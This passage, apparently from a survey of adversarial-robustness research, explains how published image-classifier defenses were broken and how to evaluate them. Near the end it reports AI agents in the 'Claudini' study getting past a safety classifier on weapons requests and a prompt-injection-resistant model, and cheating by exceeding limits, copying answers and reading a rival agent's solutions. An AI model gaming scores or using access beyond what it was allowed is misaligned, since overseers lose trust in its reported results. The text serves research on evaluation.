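where LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality. The value is large when the neighbors all lie at about the same distance. With two neighbors, for example, it is about 19 if the nearer one is at 90% of the farther one's distance and about 2.9 if it is at 50%. Ma and co-authors found that adversarial examples made with existing attacks had larger values than normal images.

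They also tried an adaptive attack, which added the LID value to the attacker's loss, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with Feinman's density detector. It succeeded on 0% of images, which should have worried them, because the attack had no limit on how far it could change the image. An attacker with no limit can swap in a different picture, so a failure rate of 100% means that the search is broken. Athalye and colleagues traced the fault to changes in which images are nearest. The gradient shows how to move relative to the current k nearest images, but as the image moves, others become the nearest and the direction is no longer right.

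The attack here needed none of the three techniques. It ignored the detector and produced adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. This attack did better than one designed around the detector, which is a reason to run both.

### Averaging over randomness

When a defense makes random choices, a gradient computed from one run may be misleading. Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the loss by 3 units under one random choice and lowers it by 1 under another, equally likely choice. Brightening the pixel raises the loss by 1 unit on average, which helps the attacker, but an attacker who saw only the second case would darken it.

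The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had published with other co-authors in 2017. The attacker tries to change the classifier's average output over all random transformations t that the defense might apply. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where E is the average over t and t₁ to tₖ are k random draws. At every step of the attack, the attacker draws new transformations, averages their gradients and moves in the resulting direction.

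This technique exactly fits the defense that Xie, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). Before classifying a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, they enlarge it to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and place it at a random position on a black 331 by 331 background. They reasoned that an attacker could not prepare for the pattern without knowing which of the 12,528 possibilities would be used. Combined with a form of adversarial training, their defense came second in a contest that tested 107 defenses against the same 156 attacks. The adversarially trained network without the randomization came 56th.

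Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the random patterns. They wrote that the strongest attack would take all 12,528 patterns into account, but that this was "computationally impossible" and might not converge. Instead, they tested attacks on 21 fixed patterns. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, to 62.9%, and a one-step attack reduced it to 32.8%, the lowest result for that network.

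In the same experiment, accuracy was 62.9% on random patterns but 0.6% on the 21 patterns the attacker had prepared for. The attack had found images that fooled the network under those 21 patterns and few others. Xie and colleagues took the gap in accuracy as evidence that random patterns protect the network, but it was at least as much evidence that 21 fixed patterns are a poor training set for an attack.

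EOT avoids the problem by drawing a fresh sample of patterns at each step, so the attacker never has to consider all 12,528 at once. As in an opinion poll, accuracy depends on how many patterns are sampled and how much they differ, and hardly at all on the total number. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

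### An error in the attack on a randomized defense

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. At each layer, their method keeps a random selection of the internal signals, favoring the large ones, scales these up and sets the rest to zero. According to Athalye and colleagues, they had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 10 random runs at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

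That result came from testing an incorrect version of the defense. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the published defense averages its answers over many random runs, and that Carlini left this step out when he rewrote the code for the 2018 study. Without averaging, the network was less accurate on clean images, so he doubled the number of signals the method samples to get back to the reported 83%, which made the defense weaker than the real one. Against a correct version that averaged 100 runs, the 2018 attack mostly failed, and even with over 10,000 steps it produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time.

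Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on the plain, unpruned network produced the chosen label on the pruned network 70% of the time, so the attack that used less information was doing better. They therefore tried a form of BPDA that runs the real defense on the forward pass and computes the gradient on the plain network. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. They warn that BPDA does not always help and often makes attacks less effective when applied carelessly.

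The verdict on the defense stood, but for two years it had rested on an attack that did not work against it. Dhillon and Carlini say they found the mistake only because both teams had released their code. An attacker who reimplements a defense can break it by accident, so a claim that a defense failed needs checking like any other. The other results can be checked too, because Athalye and colleagues published their code for all nine defenses.

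### Long computations

The last two broken defenses use a generative model, a network that has learned what the training images look like, to replace the input with a similar image that looks more like them. Finding the replacement takes many steps of computation. The gradient through all of them is a product with one factor per step, so it can become too small or too large to be much use to an attack. Over 50 steps, factors of one half give a product of about 10⁻¹⁵, and factors of two give about 10¹⁵.

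PixelDefend, by Song and co-authors, searches within a small distance of the input for the image to which its generative model assigns the highest probability. Song and co-authors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, and dismissed attacks on the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attacks would require too much computation. But the replacement image always stays close to the input, so an attacker can approximate the search with the identity function when computing gradients. BPDA, which does this, reduced accuracy to 9%, measured on 500 test images. When Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, it added no robustness.

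Samangouei and co-authors' Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, it searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, and passes that picture to the classifier. Samangouei and co-authors attacked it by computing gradients through the whole search. They fooled their most vulnerable model 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how far the image could change. As with Ma and co-authors' detector, such low success without a limit suggested that the attack was broken.

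Athalye and colleagues' answer to vanishing and exploding gradients is reparameterization. Suppose g is the cleaning step and the attacker can find a smooth function h whose outputs g leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z. The gradient has to pass through h only once, and the long computation drops out. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator itself, since a picture that G has produced should be its own closest match. The attack minimizes

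‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z)),

which is Carlini and Wagner's objective from 2016 with G(z) in place of the altered image. It always succeeded on the idealized defense, with changes 1.46 times as large as an undefended network required.

The real Defense-GAN finds only an approximate closest match. Given one of these adversarial pictures, its search ends at a slightly different picture, which the classifier often labels correctly. An early version of the study listed the defense at 0% accuracy. Later versions used BPDA on the real search and reported 55% accuracy, making this the only partial break among the seven. The attack also had a generous limit of about 0.005 per pixel, which is an ℓ2 distance of 4.0 over a digit's 784 pixels. At that distance, a person can begin to notice the changes.

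Carlini presented Defense-GAN as an open challenge in his conference talk. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) met it by combining two of the techniques. Its attack searched over z, as in reparameterization, but added random noise to G(z) at each step and averaged the loss over that noise, as in EOT. An adversarial image that still works under random noise is more likely to work after the small shifts that the defense's real search introduces. Under the same limit, accuracy fell from 55% to 3%, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and co-authors had recommended. The robustness that seemed to remain had come from an inexact search that happened to disrupt one attack. Jalal and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because their paper had originally proposed a very similar defense.

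### All nine results

The table gives the figures that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018.

| Defense | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Images | Limit (ε) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| LID detector | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
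| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The ℓ2 limits are averages per pixel. The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend are for the defense alone, although all four papers also proposed adding adversarial training.

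Carelessness does not explain why seven of the nine defenses failed. Athalye and colleagues note in their slides that most of the papers spent about half their length on evaluation. The teams ran attacks with full access to the weights, and several built attacks for their own defenses. But they all took an attack's failure to find adversarial examples as a sign that there were none. Some knew why their attacks failed. Song and co-authors described the vanishing gradients, and Xie and colleagues described the computation needed to cover every randomization pattern, but both counted the difficulty as a strength of the defense.

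The study's authors admit that they broke the parts of multi-part defenses separately and usually did not test defenses with adversarial training added. They argue that combining weak defenses seldom helps, citing work by He and colleagues. Of the defenses above, they did test thermometer encoding and PixelDefend with adversarial training, and the combination did worse than adversarial training alone or no better. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for the remaining two, but they did not show it.

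### The two claims that held up

Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of adversarial training below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Their attacks succeeded on about half the images, which indicates that the gradients are useful to an attacker, and left accuracy at 47%. Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% with their own strongest white-box attack on a similar network, so the team defending the method and the team attacking it got nearly the same number. Athalye and colleagues caution that others had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that a network trained only against ℓ∞ changes gets limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

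Na and co-authors' cascade adversarial training is a related method that takes less computation. They train one network, make adversarial examples against it with an iterative attack, and add these to the training data of a second network, whose other adversarial examples come only from one-step attacks. They also train the second network to give similar scores to a clean image and its altered version. The 15% accuracy in the table (16% in the study's text) is about what Na and co-authors had claimed, but it is poor compared with adversarial training with PGD, which keeps over 70% at the same limit of 0.015.

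Their claim held up because they had run Carlini and Wagner's attack on their own network and reported the result. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training may well be more robust, since it kept 30% accuracy under a perturbation limit twice as large, but its authors had claimed 79%.

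## Why defenses kept failing after authors began testing adaptively

The studies of 2017 and 2018 showed defenders that they should test their own defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defense, and many began to do so. In slides for his talk on *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr counted how many teams had run such an attack before outsiders re-tested their work. None of the teams behind the ten detectors of 2017 had, compared with two of the seven teams whose ICLR defenses failed in 2018 and nine of the thirteen in a new group from leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry still got past all thirteen defenses in the new group.

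The counts depend on what qualifies as an adaptive attack. At least four of the seven ICLR teams had built some attack around their own defense, including Xie and colleagues with their 21 fixed patterns, so two of seven reflects a strict standard. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) puts the last figure at ten of thirteen. The trend is clear on either count. Carlini writes that he had expected to find defenses "undeniably" better than two years before, but found them failing in the same way.

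The team picked defenses that looked interesting and would be useful for teaching, so its thirteen failures out of thirteen may overstate the failure rate for the whole field. A random sample might have included some modest claims that held up. The study is better evidence that a defense can have little or no robustness even after its authors tested it with an adaptive attack and a top conference reviewed and accepted the paper.

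### Three of the thirteen

Xiao and co-authors proposed a network that keeps only the k largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are largest and make the output jump. They intended this, because the jumps make gradients useless. They tested the network mainly with standard attacks that follow the gradient, and their best CIFAR-10 network kept about 50% accuracy.

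A toy example shows how such attacks can move in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 as a pixel brightens by 0.1, then jumps up by 0.3, and this pattern repeats. The slope is −1 wherever it exists, so an attacker who follows it to raise the loss will darken the pixel. But the loss rises by a net 0.2 for every 0.1 of brightness, so he should brighten it. To see this, he has to compare the loss at points some distance apart. Tramèr and colleagues did much the same for the real network, estimating the overall trend from its outputs at many random points around the image, and their attack cut its accuracy to below 1%.

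Roth and co-authors built a detector that relies on how an image's raw scores change when random noise is added. An adversarial image's scores tend to shift back toward the true label, whereas an ordinary image's scores shift less predictably. They considered an attacker who knew this, and searched for adversarial images that would keep their wrong label under noise, averaging over many noise samples as EOT does. That attack would make sense against a defense that checks whether the label survives noise. The detector instead checks whether the whole set of scores moves as an ordinary image's would, and an image can keep its wrong label while its scores shift in a very unusual way.

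Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective. They took an unaltered image from another class and adjusted the attacked image until the network gave both nearly the same raw scores. Because those scores were ordinary, the detector had little basis for flagging the attacked image. The new objective was also simpler than one that included the detector's statistical test, and the attacker did not have to work out how to differentiate that test.

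Breaking the last of the three defenses took almost no ingenuity. Pang and co-authors trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about which wrong labels were most likely, hoping that no single altered image would fool them all. They tested the combination with ten steps of gradient descent, each a tenth of the perturbation budget long. With those settings, a pixel reaches the edge of the allowed range only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If its gradient changes sign even once, it gets at most 80% of the way there. Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack for longer, and much of the reported robustness disappeared.

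All three teams could have done what Tramèr and colleagues did. None of the replacement attacks needed secret information or a new theory, and two were simpler than the originals. Carlini complains in his 2020 essay that there was no deep new lesson in these failures. He was most worried that the researchers knew about gradient masking, argued at length that it did not explain their results, and were wrong.

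### Sabre

Four years later the same thing happened at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference whose reviewers might be expected to think like attackers. The conference accepted Sabre, a defense that filters an input to remove adversarial noise before a model classifies it. Carlini examined Sabre in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

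The first sign was in the published results, which reported 83.57% accuracy on a speech-recognition task with no attack and about 95% under attack. An attacker can always leave a recording unchanged, so a working attack cannot raise a model's accuracy, and this one must have been malfunctioning. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, a blog post from the same month, Carlini says that the paper's own figures contained all the evidence a reader needed.

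The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. Carlini corrected one line, and accuracy under attack dropped to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When he told the Sabre team, they released new code with an extra component that their paper had not described. The new code had another bug, and changing one more line broke it too. They revised the code twice more, and Carlini broke both versions.

In the last release, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini added a minus sign, so that the attack moved against the gradient instead of along it, and accuracy fell to 4%. He showed the same change to alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, with slightly different figures. There the model had 92% accuracy on clean images and about 100% (on a subset of the images) under the attack the Sabre team supplied. Changing one character of that attack lowered accuracy by about 95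 points, to 5%.

Carlini reasoned that if one direction made the model more accurate, the other ought to make it less accurate. He did not claim to have thought hard about why reversing the sign worked. In the toy example above, the slope points in the wrong direction everywhere, so an attacker who moved the opposite way would do well. Even without understanding the cause, anyone who saw accuracy rise under attack and did not already believe in the defense would have looked for a mistake.

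Sabre is a single case, which Carlini chose because it is embarrassing and which he himself calls an anecdote. It shows that a paper with this kind of bug could get through peer review at a good conference in 2024, after a decade of published breaks and with detailed advice on evaluation freely available. It doesn't show that most defense papers have such bugs.

### Why authors attack their own defenses badly

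Testing an image defense is easy in principle. Carlini said in his talk that anyone who can train a model can attack it, because both tasks use gradient descent. Security researchers have no method this convenient for finding flaws in ordinary software. It is therefore a little surprising that so many competent people test image defenses incorrectly.

Some of the reasons are technical. The attack's search may stall because the gradients are zero, random or misleading, as happened with the network that keeps only its largest signals and with most of the ICLR defenses. The attack may use a loss that doesn't measure what the defense checks, as Roth and co-authors' did. Or the code may contain a mistake, as Sabre's did. Any of these faults can produce a high robust accuracy, so a high score alone doesn't show that a defense is good.

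A bug in an attack makes the defense look better, and a researcher who is pleased with a result has less reason to look for errors in it. Bugs in ordinary machine-learning training are easier to catch because they usually make the model worse, which prompts the researcher to find and fix them.

Authors also stop attacking when their attacks fail, a fault that is harder to see in any one paper. They have to stop at some point, but someone who wants the defense to work tends to stop sooner than someone who wants to break it. Suppose each serious idea for an attack has an independent 30% chance of breaking a flawed defense. An author who tries two ideas will miss the flaw 49% of the time, while an outsider who tries ten will miss it about 3% of the time.

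Suppose that researchers propose 100 defenses, of which 5 work and 95 do not, and that every author tries two attack ideas and gives up on any defense that breaks. If about half of the broken defenses survive, 47 of them are published along with the 5 good ones. Nine out of ten published defenses would then be broken, even though every author had tested adaptively and reported the results honestly. These numbers are invented, but they show that when most new defenses fail, most of those that pass a fairly good test can still be broken. That is how the rise in adaptive testing, from none of ten defenses to nine of thirteen, could make so little difference.

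In his 2020 essay, Carlini attributes the failures partly to a lack of skill and partly to incentives. People trained in machine learning are used to asking whether a method works, and he thinks they find it hard to adopt the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. Few reviewers can make up for this. He reports that each of the main conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers, so some were bound to reach reviewers who had never evaluated a defense. If each of 75 papers has a one in twenty chance of getting no expert reviewer, then on average nearly four will get none, and the chance that every paper gets at least one is about 2%.

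Researchers also have little incentive to break their own defenses. Someone who works on a defense for six months and then breaks it has little chance of publishing, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini says that good attacks take time, and people with limited time have little reason to spend it on an attack that would leave them without a paper if it worked. He doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately testing badly.

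Conferences add to the problem through the papers they accept. According to Carlini, reviewers tend to reject a defense unless its authors claim it works in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, so good papers with narrower claims struggle to get in. If testing against a weak attack is the easiest way to report high accuracy, then selecting for high accuracy favors weak attacks. For example, a program committee would have been more impressed by the accuracy claimed for thermometer encoding than by the figure for adversarial training, even though the thermometer encoding figure was wrong.

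Bugs, optimism and a shortage of referees trouble every field, but people notice errors in adversarial defenses more slowly. A chemist who publishes a reaction that does not work will hear from people who try to use it. Almost nobody carries out real attacks on image classifiers with changes of 8 brightness levels, so a broken defense can sit in the literature for years until a researcher such as Carlini tests it.

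### What happens to a broken paper

Usually very little happens after a defense is broken. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in a first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Formal corrections of such papers appear to be rare, and retractions rarer. The most thorough correction among the cases above is Dhillon and Carlini's erratum on stochastic activation pruning, but it corrected the attack. Jalal and colleagues came closer to what one would hope for when they revised their paper to report how to break the kind of defense it had first proposed. The Sabre team answered each break with new code, and Carlini included their reply in his paper.

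Someone who finds a broken defense's original paper will see a figure such as thermometer encoding's 79% and may have no way of knowing that it is wrong, because the correction is in a different paper. That paper may cover a dozen defenses and name none of them in its title. There is still a case for leaving the original papers as they are, since a defense that fails is not fraud and the idea behind it may be worth reading about.

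Outsiders also get little credit for checking defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues point out that researchers do not generally consider breaking one defense a publishable contribution. That is why the well-known studies break eight, ten or thirteen defenses at a time and look for a common failure. Outsiders may never retest a defense left out of these studies.

Even a willing checker may be unable to run the code. To build a test set, the same team searched more than 600,000 papers and ended up with 211 varied defenses that had public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could get only 46 to run, so they could not even begin an independent test of roughly four in five. Most of those depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. The team notes that this does not make those papers wrong.

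### Automating the attack

If careful attacks are scarce because few experts can make them and nobody rewards the work, a program that attacked defenses automatically would help a good deal. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to the defense. The three cases above show why someone would think so, since the attacker had to work out that one needed a different way of estimating the gradient, another a different loss, and the third simply more steps.

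In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) reasoned that expert attacks are mostly assembled from reusable parts, such as a choice of loss or a way around a step with no gradient. They had a program search through combinations of these parts and compared it with AutoAttack, then the standard fixed set of strong attacks, on 24 defenses. On 10 of them, the search produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better. So a program can do some of the tailoring if the parts it needs are among those it searches.

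Language models can in principle go further, since they can read the paper and write new code. The 2025 benchmark tests this. An agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and act on the results, receives a defense's description and code and has to produce images that defeat it. Scoring needs no human judgment, because running the defense on the images shows whether the attack worked. Of the 75 defenses, 51 are implementations from real research code, and 24 are exercises from a self-study course that rewrites real defenses to be as clear as possible.

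Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, report these results.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises contain the same kinds of defense as the research code, so the difficulty of finding the right idea probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the columns. Much of the difficulty seems to be in understanding somebody else's messy program. The models may also have seen solutions to the course, which has been public since 2020. The two Claude models score about the same on the exercises, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many real defenses, so measuring progress on the exercises alone would have missed most of the improvement.

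There are some reasons for caution about the real-defense figures. The team notes that a success on the benchmark is not a definitive break of the published defense, because they may have chosen poor settings or simplified versions. Some of the defenses had already been broken in print, though giving the agents the attack paper did not help them much. The 37% figure is for the models of mid-2025, and the best score in the first version, only months earlier, was 21%, so it would be unwise to treat any of these numbers as a limit.

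*Claudini* (2026), a study by researchers in Germany and Britain, automates a narrower job with stronger agents. The researchers fixed the form of the attack on language models and the score that measures its progress, then asked the agents to write better search programs. The agents started from a library of more than 30 published methods and repeatedly wrote a new program, ran it and checked its score.

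One target was a safeguard model from OpenAI that judges whether messages are safe. On 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published method got past it 47.5% of the time. Two independent runs of the agent loop reached 75% and 80%. The other target was a model trained by its developers to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Against this model, the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82% of cases, and the best of the agents' methods succeeded in all 50. The agents had developed these methods on unrelated models and an unrelated task.

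The second result is impressive, but it comes from a much better generic attack. It is not quite adaptive in the sense used so far, because nothing in the method was designed for the model it broke. The agents mostly recombined and tuned ideas from the library, and did far worse without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the main agent, the best training loss (lower is better) was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with only one method to start from.

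The agents also cheated. Late in one run, after an agent had stopped finding legitimate improvements, it lengthened the attack text beyond the permitted limit and searched for random seeds that happened to score well. This raised its score without improving its attacks on new requests. Another agent found that it could copy the answer it was supposed to produce into its starting point. A third began looking at the solutions of a rival agent on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and rewind the run. An agent that raises its score without improving its attack has the same fault as a defender who raises robust accuracy without improving the defense, and in both cases someone had to check more than the score to notice.

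The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is no longer true as stated. Machines can now do the searching and tuning, often better than people have bothered to. But people still chose the goal in *Claudini*, and most real defenses survived in the benchmark, where the agents had to do the entire job. Nobody has yet shown an automatic attacker that can be relied on to find a flaw if there is one.

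*Claudini* proposes that surviving such an automated attack should be the minimum requirement for a new defense. This seems right as a minimum, but the agents' failure to break 63% of real defenses in 2025 does not show that those defenses were robust.

AI agents could make it easier to keep attacking a defense after the first attempts fail. They have no paper to lose if an attack succeeds, and running one overnight takes less effort than persuading a busy specialist to spend two days on somebody else's code. In the invented example above, trying ten attack ideas per defense instead of two would leave about 3 broken defenses beside the 5 good ones, instead of 47. That assumes each new idea has an independent chance of success. Agents that mostly rework published methods will tend to miss the same things each time, so the real gain would be smaller, and smallest for a defense that fails in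 some new way.

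## The evaluation guidelines and what passing them shows

By 2018, many defense papers had made the same few mistakes, so the researchers who kept finding them began to write down how to test a defense properly. Athalye and colleagues ended their study of the ICLR defenses with three rules.

The first guideline is to state a realistic threat model. A defender may keep some things secret, but under the guidelines a threat model is convincing only if the attacker can submit inputs and knows both the network's design and how it was trained. The threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time either. By this standard, a defense is no more robust than another just because an attacker needs ten seconds instead of one to find an adversarial example. Cryptographers do rely on attackers running out of time, but their safety margins are vastly larger than a factor of ten.

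The second rule is to make specific claims that others can test. They can do that only if they can run the defense, so Athalye and colleagues ask for the code and the trained weights. Four of the nine defenses they examined had complete public code at the time, and they spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues.

The third rule is to attack adaptively. A defender who changes his defense after testing it, as the Sabre team did three times, needs to test it again with attacks designed for the new version.

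### The fuller advice of 2019 and 2020

Carlini and eight co-authors expanded these rules into a guide in February 2019. They included Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, and Goodfellow, who had worked on thermometer encoding. Carlini had helped to break both defenses.

The guide's main advice is that once designers have finished a defense, they should switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that it is ineffective. Designers can easily believe the job is done after they have spent months making a defense work and the standard attacks fail. The guide advises them to ask which attacks could possibly defeat the defense and show that each one fails. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because other people tuned those settings on other defenses. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors included an attacker who doesn't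 know about the defense, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. In the guide, they say they regret not making this explicit and ask people not to cite the study as a reason to test against such an attacker.

Much of the guide consists of ways to find out whether an attack is working. Some of the most useful are these:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not finished. This check would have exposed the ten-step attack that Pang and co-authors ran on their group of networks.
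- If the defense makes random choices, fix them and confirm that the attack now works. Then bring the randomness back gradually.
- Take out the part that is supposed to protect the network and attack what remains. If the network still looks robust, something is wrong with the attack.
- Try a newly invented attack on a defense that others have already broken. It is easy to design an attack that never works on anything.
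- Include attacks that played no part in training, since a network can learn to resist one particular attack.

After breaking thirteen defenses in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added advice on designing attacks. They recommend starting with the simplest attack that could work and adding to it only when it fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. Their own attacks were all simpler than the adaptive attacks in the papers they examined.

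The guidelines also call for a consistent loss, in which a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can fail, because the network may classify the image with the highest loss correctly. The ordinary training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, can have this fault. Suppose a classifier chooses among three labels, and an attacker is comparing two altered versions of an image.

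| | True label | Second label | Third label | Classifier is | Training loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | right | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| Version B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | wrong | 0.80 | +0.11 |

An attacker who maximizes the training loss will choose version A, which doesn't fool the classifier, over version B, which does. An attacker who maximizes the margin will choose B. The margin is the highest raw score of any wrong label minus the raw score of the true label, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

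### Five signs of a failing attack

Most readers of a defense paper will not run any attacks, but they can check its tables for five results listed by Athalye and colleagues. Each suggests that gradient masking has stopped an attack from working. The reasoning behind all five is much the same. An attacker with more freedom can do everything that an attacker with less freedom can do, so a good attack should never do worse when the attacker is given more freedom.

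1. *A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.* An iterative attack could have stopped after one large step, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, although there are better points farther away. Xie and colleagues' tests of random resizing had this sign.

2. *Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.* This was the sign in the tests of thermometer encoding. Anyone with the weights can run a black-box attack too, so if he does worse by using them, the gradients are misleading him. A strong defense would stop both attacks, and would not make knowledge a handicap.

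3. *An attack with no limit on the changes fails on some images.* This gave away the faulty attack on Ma and co-authors' detector, since an attacker with no limit can simply swap in a different picture. The guide of 2019 gives a version of this test that needs no attack at all. If every pixel value may change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image into the same plain gray square. A classifier has to give all of those squares the same label, which is right for one CIFAR-10 image in ten, so a paper that reports more than 10% accuracy at this limit has made a mistake.

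4. *Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.* Random noise is so much weaker than a deliberate change of the same size that an attack following a useful gradient ought to succeed wherever 100,000 random tries within the limit do.

5. *Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.* An image that stays within 4 brightness levels of the original also stays within 8, so every success at the lower limit is available at the higher one. The success rate should rise substantially when the limit does. If it levels off below 100%, the attack is unable to use the extra room.

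These results are useful to a reviewer because none of them could come from a good attack on a strong defense. But their absence doesn't rule out masked gradients, because Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case.

### Counting the best attack on each image

If an author runs several attacks and reports the lowest accuracy under any one of them, the result can overstate the defense's robustness, because different attacks may fool the network on different images. In the invented example below, with ten images, ✓ means that the network still gives the right label.

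| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Better attack on each image | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 30% |

An attacker who has both methods can try both on every image, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 30%. A paper that gave only the first two rows would report 60%, even though both rows are accurate.

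In symbols, let r(a, x) be 1 if the network labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if not. The two ways of reporting are related by

average over x of [ min over a of r(a, x) ] ≤ min over a of [ average over x of r(a, x) ].

The left side uses the best attack on each image, while the right side uses the single attack that does best overall. Carlini and colleagues recommend the left side, which requires no new attack runs, though they add that the two figures are often very close in practice. Comparing attacks image by image also makes the second warning sign easier to spot, since a black-box attack may be weaker on average and still succeed on some images where the white-box attack fails.

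### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guide could fail to test their defenses properly. They thought this happened because someone had to choose the attack's settings by hand for each new defense. They therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack, which anyone can run on any classifier.

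Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. Each starts with large steps, twice the limit ε, to explore the allowed range. At set points during its 100 steps, the program checks its progress. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image it has found.

One version uses the ordinary training loss and the other uses a new one,

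DLR(x, y) = −( Z_y − max over i≠y of Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ ),

where Z_y is the true label's raw score, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true label scores 5 and the next two score 2 and 1, the loss is −3/4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −300/400, which is the same. Large scores had made attacks on defensive distillation fail in 2016, and the division removes that problem. In the package, this version also aims at nine wrong labels in turn.

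The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, so it needs no gradients. AutoAttack counts the model as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack for three of the networks that Croce and Hein tested: Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, one by Atzmon and co-authors, and one by Xiao and co-authors that keeps only its largest signals.

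| | Mądry and colleagues | Atzmon and co-authors | Xiao and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| PGD, training loss | 44.75% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| PGD, new loss | 44.28% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
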